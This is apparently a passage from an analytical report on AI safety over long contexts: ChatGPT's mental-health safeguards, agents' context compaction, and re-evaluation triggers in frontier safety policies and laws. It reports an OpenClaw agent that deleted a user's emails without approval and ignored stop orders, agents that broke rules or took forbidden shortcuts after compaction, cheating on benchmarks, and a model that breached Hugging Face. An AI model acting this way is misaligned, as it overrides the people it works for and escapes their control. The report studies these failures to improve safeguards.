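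One of these tests directly addressed the August problem. OpenAI wrote long conversations based on real situations, chosen because the model was likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It also said that the October version was safer than its predecessor when users asked for self-harm instructions, and that its safety held up better over long conversations. This was the first result OpenAI had published on whether its fix held up as a chat continued, but the company did not say in the post how many turns or tokens counted as long.

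It is also unclear whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations, and the difference is large. If one reply in 20 failed and the failures were independent, the chance of getting through 20 replies without one would be

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

If 95% of whole conversations were free of failures, the result would be far more reassuring.

The most widely quoted figures come from a test that did not single out long conversations. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. These reductions are relative to GPT-4o's rate, which OpenAI did not publish. If GPT-4o had answered badly in 40 of 100 difficult cases, a 52% reduction would still leave about 19. The clinicians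 agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. If half of all responses were undesirable, two people answering at random would agree half the time.

### What happened when OpenAI measured again

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published alongside the October post, gives scores for the old and new versions. Two weeks later, OpenAI scored both versions again for its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The table shows the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules.

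| Subject | August version, scored in October | October version, scored in October | August version, scored in November | October version, scored in November | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

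Both reports show a very large improvement on mental health and an 8.5-point gain on self-harm instructions. But the six-point gain on self-harm intent had disappeared by November, and the August version's score on emotional reliance rose by 18 points between reports. OpenAI had warned that the two newest tests might change, so these shifts most likely come from differences in the questions or the scoring. A difference of a few points between models on these tests therefore means little.

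In the November document, OpenAI describes such tests as "typically very long conversations", with bad replies from older models already written into the earlier turns. Much like Anthropic's tests on real conversations that had gone wrong, these are demanding tests of whether a model can recover. But a model may do badly because the conversation is long or because it copies the bad replies in it, and a single score doesn't separate the two causes.

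GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on OpenAI's tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Early measurements with real users suggested a possible decline on emotional reliance and a slight improvement on mental health, but both results were uncertain. OpenAI noticed the lower test scores because it had added both subjects to the tests it runs before every release, and it would have missed them if it had only fixed the problem once in an earlier model.

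All of these tests used fixed conversations, in which the model writes only the last reply. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests with simulated users that reply to the model, which it also used for GPT-5.4. Such tests matter for emotional reliance in particular, because the tenth message may be very different if the model has gently encouraged someone to call a friend than if it has flattered them.

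### Safety summaries

The next change dealt with warning signs that appear gradually. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that ChatGPT had become better at recognising them across long conversations. It promised details, which it published on 14 May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user had written earlier. The company added safety summaries to catch signs of serious risk spread over separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note when a conversation contains such signs. If a later conversation raises a related concern, ChatGPT receives the note and can refuse to give dangerous details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time and does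 not use them to personalise other chats.

The summaries use memory to make the product safer, whereas the Raine complaint alleges that memory deepened dependence. The summaries also take up very little of the context window. A 100-word note takes about 130 tokens, while the conversation it came from might take tens of thousands.

OpenAI tested the changes in simulated high-risk conversations, counting how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The retraining probably accounts for most of this, because the model doesn't need a summary of earlier messages when the whole chat still fits in its context window. In tests spanning several conversations, where the summaries matter most, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

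OpenAI did not publish the scores behind these percentages, but they limit what the scores could have been. If the share of safe responses rose by half and could not exceed 100%, it must have started at no more than

100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67%.

If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the score started at 50% or below. On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these long suicide and self-harm cases before the update. Yet the previous October, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The newer test was evidently much harder, probably because the danger was clear only from messages spread through the chat. ChatGPT scored well on one set of long conversations but not on another, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for "long-conversation safety".

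OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because users may never see the notes about them. If a note wrongly records that someone threatened a relative, ChatGPT may treat innocent questions with suspicion, and if it leaves out a threat, the next chat starts without the warning. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes, so the extra caution does not seem to have made those chats much worse for ordinary users.

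All the evidence for these repairs comes from OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over the same behaviour and chose the test cases, the scoring and the figures to publish. The clinicians who provided ratings are somewhat more independent, but they worked with the company and judged the October update, not the summaries. Outsiders could repeat the tests on single conversations if OpenAI released the cases with their lengths. The summaries would be harder to check, since OpenAI decides when to write one and has not said how long it keeps them. According to the complaint, Adam Raine's crisis lasted for months, so a summary that expired after a few weeks would have missed much of it.

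## Compaction: what agents forget when the window fills

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue blamed compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. She said the summary had left out her instruction. Several research teams have since measured how often instructions disappear this way and what agents do afterwards.

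### The deleted emails

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs commands on its user's computer. According to Yue's posts, which Willison reproduced on 23 February, she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. It then ran commands to throw out everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

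Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. The researcher Kate Crawford, quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

The cause is also uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed something. And the lost instruction does not explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

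Ahmed reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her trial on the small inbox was a safety test with a short input. The agent passed, but the trial could not reveal the problem because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### How compaction works

At each step, an agent's model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the context. When the context reaches a certain size, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far. The software then discards the history and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. This usually happens when the context fills 90 to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

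The software can repeat this as often as necessary. If it compacts at *T* tokens, each summary takes up *s* tokens, and it compacts *k* times, the agent can work through

*T* + *k*(*T* − *s*)

tokens in total. With a threshold of 200,000 tokens, summaries of 5,000 and ten compactions, that comes to 2.15 million. The window is no larger than before, and the model never has more than 200,000 tokens in its context at once.

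The model writes each summary before anyone knows what the rest of the session will require. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) therefore describes a summary as a prediction, and says rewording the history can change how cautious the agent thinks it should be. A rule such as "ask me first" is easy to leave out because, unlike the task itself, it isn't needed for the agent to continue.

### How often instructions survive

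Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the email incident with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They asked the model to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until told, let the context grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it, and sent a message such as "continue". They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random starting points with five wordings of that message. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted some without approval afterwards.

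The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was present (8%). Counting only the sessions with deleted emails would therefore miss most of the cases where the instruction was lost.

The team then ran a larger test with 15 instructions that limit how an agent may do a task without changing its goal. They placed each one at the start of 50 long histories, which gave 750 cases for each compaction method and type of session (chat, tool use, or online research). On average, only 17% of the instructions remained after compaction.

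Results varied widely around this average. Two methods that don't ask a language model for a summary, including one that keeps only the last five turns, preserved almost nothing. GPT-5.4 mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the type of session. The chats were the hardest, probably in part because the team had built each history from about 128 separate conversations, so the subject changed more often than it would with most real users.

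Survival also fell as the history grew longer. In the tool sessions, it reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, it was 36% for gpt-oss-120b with the same summary prompt as in the email experiment. The summaries stayed about the same length, so those of the longer histories had to cover ten times as much material in the same space. This resembles the dilution that makes guard models miss an unsafe passage in a long document.

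Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to survive compaction by calling it an important constraint, repeating it, or giving it later in the session, closer to the request for a summary. None of these steps preserved instructions reliably. When Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real bug reports and feature requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

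### Rule-breaking before and after compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do after compaction removes a rule from their context. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did harmless work, the software compacted the history, and a user asked for something the rule forbade. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models.

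With the rule still in the context, no model ever broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs.

| Model | Violations with no rule given | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
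| All seven | 47% | 30% |

The first column shows how often the models took the forbidden action without being told not to. Giving them the rule lowered the rate from 47% to zero, and compaction raised it to 30%, undoing nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often after compaction than with no rule at all, but 27 runs per model in each condition are too few to be sure.

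Long inputs alone can't explain the result, because the histories were short. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, and never when he put the rule back into the same summary.

The model that writes the summary mattered more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 looks safe in the table because its own summaries usually kept the rule, but it broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A safety test of the acting model is therefore weak evidence of how safely a product will behave if it uses a different model or prompt to write its summaries.

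The 30% figure also depends on how short the summaries are, and Chen deliberately used a tight word limit. In a separate comparison, violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Four rounds of compaction raised violations to 78%.

Violations rose most, by 50 points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for widely accepted prohibitions, such as the one against disclosing someone's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse many requests that break these prohibitions, so they can do so without the rule in context. A developer that tested only for widely recognised harms after compaction would see little change, even though a company relying on its own rules could lose much of its protection.

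Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Missing Boundary* that agents can work safely from a summary if it includes the limits on what they may do. They tested five models on ordinary office and technical work in which a forbidden shortcut became available partway through. Agents took no unauthorised actions when the summary kept the limits, but when the team deliberately left the limits out, agents took an unauthorised action in 87% of runs. The 87% figure does not measure how often compaction removes such limits.

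### Keeping the rules outside the summary

*Governance Decay* proposes storing the rules separately and inserting them word for word after every compaction, which Chen calls pinning. With pinning, violations fell to zero for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens. Three of the models also completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, so pinning did not make them too cautious to be useful.

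Some software already protects part of the context from compaction. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that compaction left alone, but an increase of 50 points when a user had given the same rule in conversation. A company can put its permanent rules in the system prompt, but users who think of a restriction halfway through a session, or who can't edit the system prompt, don't have this protection.

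Software therefore needs a way to recognise rules as they come up. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the software attached to the summary. With this list, 90–95% of instructions survived. On questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the instruction, the acting model's score rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. But the list only grows, so a real product would also need to remove instructions that the user has withdrawn.

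Restoring a rule after compaction doesn't always prevent violations. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional email and spam. Repeating the rule after a summary like that gives the agent two conflicting accounts of its task, and it might take "continue" as permission to delete.

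### Why usefulness benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on much longer and more realistic work, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold between 380,000 and 160,000 tokens. At 380,000, the models compacted at most about twice per run, while at 160,000, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 15 to 28 times. Even so, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, barely changed. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on reproducing papers but stayed level on rebuilding programs.

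The instructions for rebuilding a program included three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't build on the original's code. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The cheating that the team observed had begun before the first compaction, so the omissions did not explain it.

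The benchmarks don't reveal such losses. The goal is fixed and the agent saves its progress in files, so after compaction it can reread them and recover most of what it needs. The files don't contain a rule against using the internet, but an agent that has lost that rule can score just as well because the score counts how many of the program's tests pass.

Some benchmarks make the loss even harder to see. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) repeats the original task instruction to the agent after compaction and scores whether it finishes the job. This is a fair way to compare how well summaries preserve progress, but it also restores any rule in that instruction, even if the summary dropped it.

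Salle and colleagues examined 44 real programming sessions in which users gave 269 constraints as they went. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. The last two rates are about six times the first. The gap is large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the first rate is based on about six lost requirements out of 96.

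The 81% is far above the 17% in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The 81% comes from Claude Code sessions, while the 17% comes mostly from small open-weight models summarising histories in which researchers had inserted an unrelated instruction. The higher figure is probably closer to what programmers experience with a good commercial agent, but it covers a single compaction, and a long session may have many.

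### What a larger window changes

A larger window delays compaction. Suppose a session produces 800,000 tokens, and the software compacts the context whenever the window is 90% full, leaving a 5,000-token summary each time. It would compact four times with a 200,000-token window and never with a million-token window. The user's original words would then stay in the context, as with the higher default for GPT-6.1 Sol, but with much more text after them.

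In the email experiment, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, which supports keeping the full history up to about 100,000 tokens. None of these studies compares the same rule at 800,000 tokens with and without compaction. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on GPT-5.4 mini alone and judged it too expensive to test newer models with million-token windows.

If the agent compacts early instead, each summary covers less text and is more likely to keep an instruction, but the agent needs more summaries, and each is another chance to lose it. Repeating the rules near the end of the context may help whether compaction is early or late, because it protects them from being lost in the summary and puts them close to the agent's next step.

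If the software sets its compaction threshold as a percentage of the window, a larger window also affects users who never come near the new limit. A session of 300,000 tokens that used to run on a summary would now run on the full text.

### What developers report about compaction

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presented compaction as a selling point. It introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows, "coherently working over millions of tokens in a single task". The following month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) listed compaction among the improvements in the next Codex model.

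The sections on basic safety and model-specific risks in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) cover forbidden content, jailbreaks, malware, prompt injection and data destruction. OpenAI describes none of these tests as checking whether an instruction survives compaction. The data destruction test comes closest, because it measures whether the model preserves changes that a user makes while it is working, and a bad summary could undermine that kind of restraint. OpenAI does not say whether any run was long enough to trigger compaction.

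The companies' developer guides acknowledge that summaries lose information. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends writing a custom summary prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs", and offers a way to keep recent turns word for word. It gives no figure for how often the default drops an instruction. Keeping recent turns wouldn't have preserved an instruction like Yue's, which came at the start of the job.

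OpenAI states in its guide that the declarations telling a model which tools it can use survive repeated automatic compaction. For the rest of the history, it promises only to carry forward "key prior state and reasoning". The compacted result is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a customer can't read it to check whether a rule is still there, and would have to test the agent by asking it to do something forbidden.

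Developers already use compaction when they measure what their models can do, as Anthropic did in its web-search test of Opus 4.6. Safety tests could use it too, since Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, can run evaluations with compaction switched on. The institute's *Compaction* explains how to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's own versions.

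## When company frameworks and laws require a new evaluation

Anthropic expanded Claude Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, with no other announced change. Six sets of rules might require a company that does this to test the model again. Three are policies that companies wrote for themselves: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

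None of the six frameworks and laws lists a longer context window as a re-evaluation trigger, a stated condition under which a developer must test a model again. Whether a longer window requires a new evaluation depends on how broadly one reads their more general wording.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Operative words | New evaluation for the longer window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Voluntary, in effect since July 2026 | "significantly more capable" | Not required |
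| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Voluntary; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 | "significant change in the deployment conditions" | Arguable |
| Google's framework, version 3.1 | Voluntary, published in April 2026 | "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" | Not required if only the limit changes, arguable after retraining |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | "have changed or will change materially" | Arguable, with the best case for yes |
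| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "substantially modified" | Depends on the company's own definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Close to California's | Not yet |

### Anthropic: reports that follow the calendar

When Sonnet 4's context window grew in August 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was in force. It called for a full assessment of a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training computation with efficiency gains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Raising the context limit adds no training computation, and Sonnet 4 was less than three months old, so the policy didn't require a new assessment. The six-month rule did limit how long small changes could accumulate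 without one.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this system with Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, but it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, even if it has released no new model. Each Risk Report covers all the models on public sale at a given date, and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic argues how likely these models are to contribute to a catastrophe, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

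A Risk Report will therefore eventually cover a model whose window has grown, even if no system card does. But it may take a while. Under the current version 3.4, a report can describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication. If Anthropic extended a window the day after that cut-off, the next report might not appear for

30 days + 6 months ≈ 7 months.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4's successor only seven weeks after extending Sonnet 4's window.

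The policy also doesn't require the evaluations in a Risk Report to be new or to use the full window. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and a model with a longer window is very similar to the earlier version.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Version 3.0 limited the comparison to models in the latest Risk Report. The comparison now also includes models analysed in system cards and other public documents, so fewer releases will qualify. Extending an existing model's context window would rarely qualify, particularly as the analysis covers only chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated AI research.

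Anthropic also promises that when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy changes. A longer context window can weaken a safeguard without triggering this promise, because the company's practice need not change. If a filter misses dangerous passages in very long inputs, as many guard models do, Anthropic can run exactly the filter it described and still have less protection than before.

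A finding about context length would fit in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), under its discussion of "context-dependent misalignment". Anthropic argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment of this kind is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The term presumably covers any bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations, such as a model behaving well at 10,000 tokens and badly at 900,000.

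### OpenAI: a change in deployment conditions

Of the company policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the wording that best fits a context extension. It covers new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a danger threshold not already addressed in an earlier safeguards report. One example is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. The change counts if earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result.

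A fivefold increase in the window could well be a significant new feature, since companies advertise it as one. It is harder to tell whether the earlier reports still apply, because that depends on how much context the testers let the model use, and OpenAI's system cards mostly omit this. OpenAI's interpretation may also be narrow, since its head of safety systems defended the lack of a GPT-4.1 system card partly by saying that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it.

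According to OpenAI, a group of its safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can request further evaluation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

The framework also covers only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from the risks it tests for under the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring of how people use its models. The framework would therefore not require a new evaluation if a longer window made ChatGPT more likely to encourage emotional dependence, although OpenAI now tests for that anyway.

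The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had determined that its coming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's existing thresholds to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Hacking and escapes from test environments prompted the rewrite, which might leave the sentence on deployment conditions unchanged or remove it.

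### Google: a check that starts after training

Google assesses a new frontier model against its danger thresholds before the first external release. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google promised a further risk assessment for later versions of a model if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google must believe the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

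Google checks for such an increase when it completes a run of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Raising the context window limit alone involves no such run, so it doesn't trigger the check.

Training the model further to extend its window would trigger the check, which is based on the model's origin, size, performance on general benchmarks and modality (the kinds of input it handles, such as text or video). Window length isn't on the list, but a much better score on a long-context retrieval test might count as a material increase in performance. Google could then run lighter versions of its danger tests to confirm that the model was still below the thresholds. If the prompts in those tests were short, the model would probably score about the same with either window.

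A reasonable defence of this approach is that Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level, so a modest gain between assessments shouldn't take it by surprise. Its testers also try to give the model the tools, software and computation that real systems built on it are likely to have. If they tested an agent with the longest window Google might ever sell, a later increase in the limit would need no new test, but the framework doesn't require them to test at that length.

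An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement overall but objects that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Under the two-part test, for example, Google decides whether performance has risen materially and whether the rise matters. If Google decided that no new report was needed, an outsider would see only that none had appeared.

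### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator, before putting a model on the market. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable.

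One example the code gives of such grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances, such as through further training, new tools or an "increase in inference compute". Affordances are features of how a model is set up and made available that affect what people can do with it. The code's list of them includes computational power and scalability, with "high-volume data processing" as an example. A million-token window lets the model process more data at once and uses more computation per request, so it fits the description fairly well, even though the code never mentions context length.

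Two other examples could also apply. One is a material change in how people use the model, and companies sell long windows for new uses. The other is a development that undermines the tests' external validity, or how well they predict behaviour outside the test. If every test input was under 200,000 tokens, a fivefold extension weakens that prediction.

The argument against an update depends on the word "materially". A company could say that a longer window adds no knowledge and leaves the safeguards the same. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons but less convincing for cyberattacks, because a long window makes it easier to search a whole code base for weaknesses.

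The code is much stricter than the company policies about timing. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before offering the change to customers, though it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says companies must complete the process "ahead of a significant update" to an existing model.

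Even a change too small to trigger an immediate update may require one later. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One exemption applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last report. On a literal reading, a company that extends the context window of one of these models loses the exemption, however small the effect on risk, because the phrase doesn't include the word "materially". The company can still skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe.

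The last exemption could be a loophole for longer context windows. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. If the benchmarks used short prompts, an extended model would easily pass, because it is the same model. The company must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, and know of no difference in affordances likely to increase the risk materially. A company that had never tested long inputs could honestly say it knew of none, although the code tells companies to allow a safety margin for missing information.

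The code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Companies choose the trigger points and must justify them in their frameworks. The code suggests basing them on factors such as time, training compute, user access and affordances, so a company could name a window size as a trigger point without any change to the code.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For the past four months, it has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. No well-known case has yet settled whether a longer context window is a material change.

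The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address one kind of modification, in which a company modifies someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, the company takes on the duties of the model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Extending the context window of a downloaded model with a few thousand short texts uses far less computation than that.

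### California and New York

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

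A company can therefore write a definition that includes longer context windows or one that leaves them out. But it must follow the definition it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes the state's rule firmer than a voluntary policy.

SB 53 requires large developers to include in their reports a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. If a framework doesn't call for a new assessment after a context extension, the company could publish a new report that relies on the old results. The law therefore adds little to the testing that the company's own policy already requires.

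Companies keep these legal commitments in separate documents. Anthropic says in its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit both the California law and the EU code. The document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires OpenAI to have. The Preparedness Framework alone therefore doesn't show whether a longer window requires a new report from OpenAI.

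Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, a company that extends a context window has no obligations under it. Afterwards, much the same question about substantial modification is likely to arise in New York. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

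### Why the triggers miss longer windows

The laws resemble the company policies because legislators built on them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, 11 other companies followed, and these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The companies designed their frameworks around the worry that a newly trained model might be far more dangerous than the last.

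Training computation was a natural thing to measure for that purpose. A developer knows the figure before training starts, and models trained with much more computation have usually been more capable. But a long window needs little of it. Meta used about 800 billion tokens of training to extend Llama 3.1 405B from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, out of 15.6 trillion in total:

800 billion ÷ 15.6 trillion ≈ 5%.

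The share of computation was somewhat higher, since long sequences require more computation per token. Still, extending the context window sixteenfold raised effective compute by far less than the fourfold threshold in Anthropic's old policy.

Other triggers depend on whether the model is a new release, as Anthropic's different treatment of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 suggests. A release has a name, a date and a team responsible for the system card, but the people who run the product may be the ones who set a new context limit.

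The third common feature is a focus on catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares all 12 companies' policies, lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. These are levels at which a given ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. SB 53 sets a similar threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

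Most observed long-context failures fall below that threshold. They include deleted email, invented answers about documents and weaker safeguards in long conversations about suicide. A company could comply with every catastrophe-based trigger without testing for any of these failures.

The EU code is broader. Its examples of possible risks include public mental health, and it defines harmful manipulation partly in terms of "multi-turn interactions", but the manipulation must target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A serious incident may also be grounds for updating a Model Report, and companies must report a death linked to their model within 10 days of learning of the link. These rules could force a new assessment after a long conversation leads to serious harm, but they would not prevent the first such case.

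### The case for narrow triggers

Companies change their products constantly, so requiring a full evaluation for every change would be unworkable. The EU code suggests 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for testers to design, run and analyse most evaluations. If a company made one relevant change a week and allowed four weeks for each evaluation, it would always have four under way. Most would cover changes that made no difference, such as a 5% larger context window, and testers would have less time for the next new model.

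Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, one round came three days late because the team was still improving its methods for getting the best performance out of the model. Anthropic judged that the delay had produced better evaluations, and extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". A rule that leads to many rushed tests could make safety documents longer and less informative.

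A company can also withdraw a longer window within hours by lowering the limit, whereas it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the things that affect when a developer needs to assess a model. A company could therefore extend the window, watch for misuse and reverse the decision if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring among the ways the company manages risk after release.

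Lowering the context limit works only if the company notices the problem. Anthropic took about a month to fix its long-context routing error, and gradual failures in private conversations are even harder to spot. An attacker who gets useful help on the first day also keeps it after the company lowers the limit.

Competition is another argument against delay. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". As with GPT-4.1, rivals' million-token windows weaken the case for delay when the worry is catastrophic misuse, but not when a customer depends on a particular product.

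The burden of testing is a strong reason not to run a full catastrophic-risk assessment for each new context limit, but a much weaker reason not to repeat a small set of tests. The EU code already distinguishes full assessments from lighter tests. The lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full assessment, so a company could run them on a longer window in far less than 20 days.

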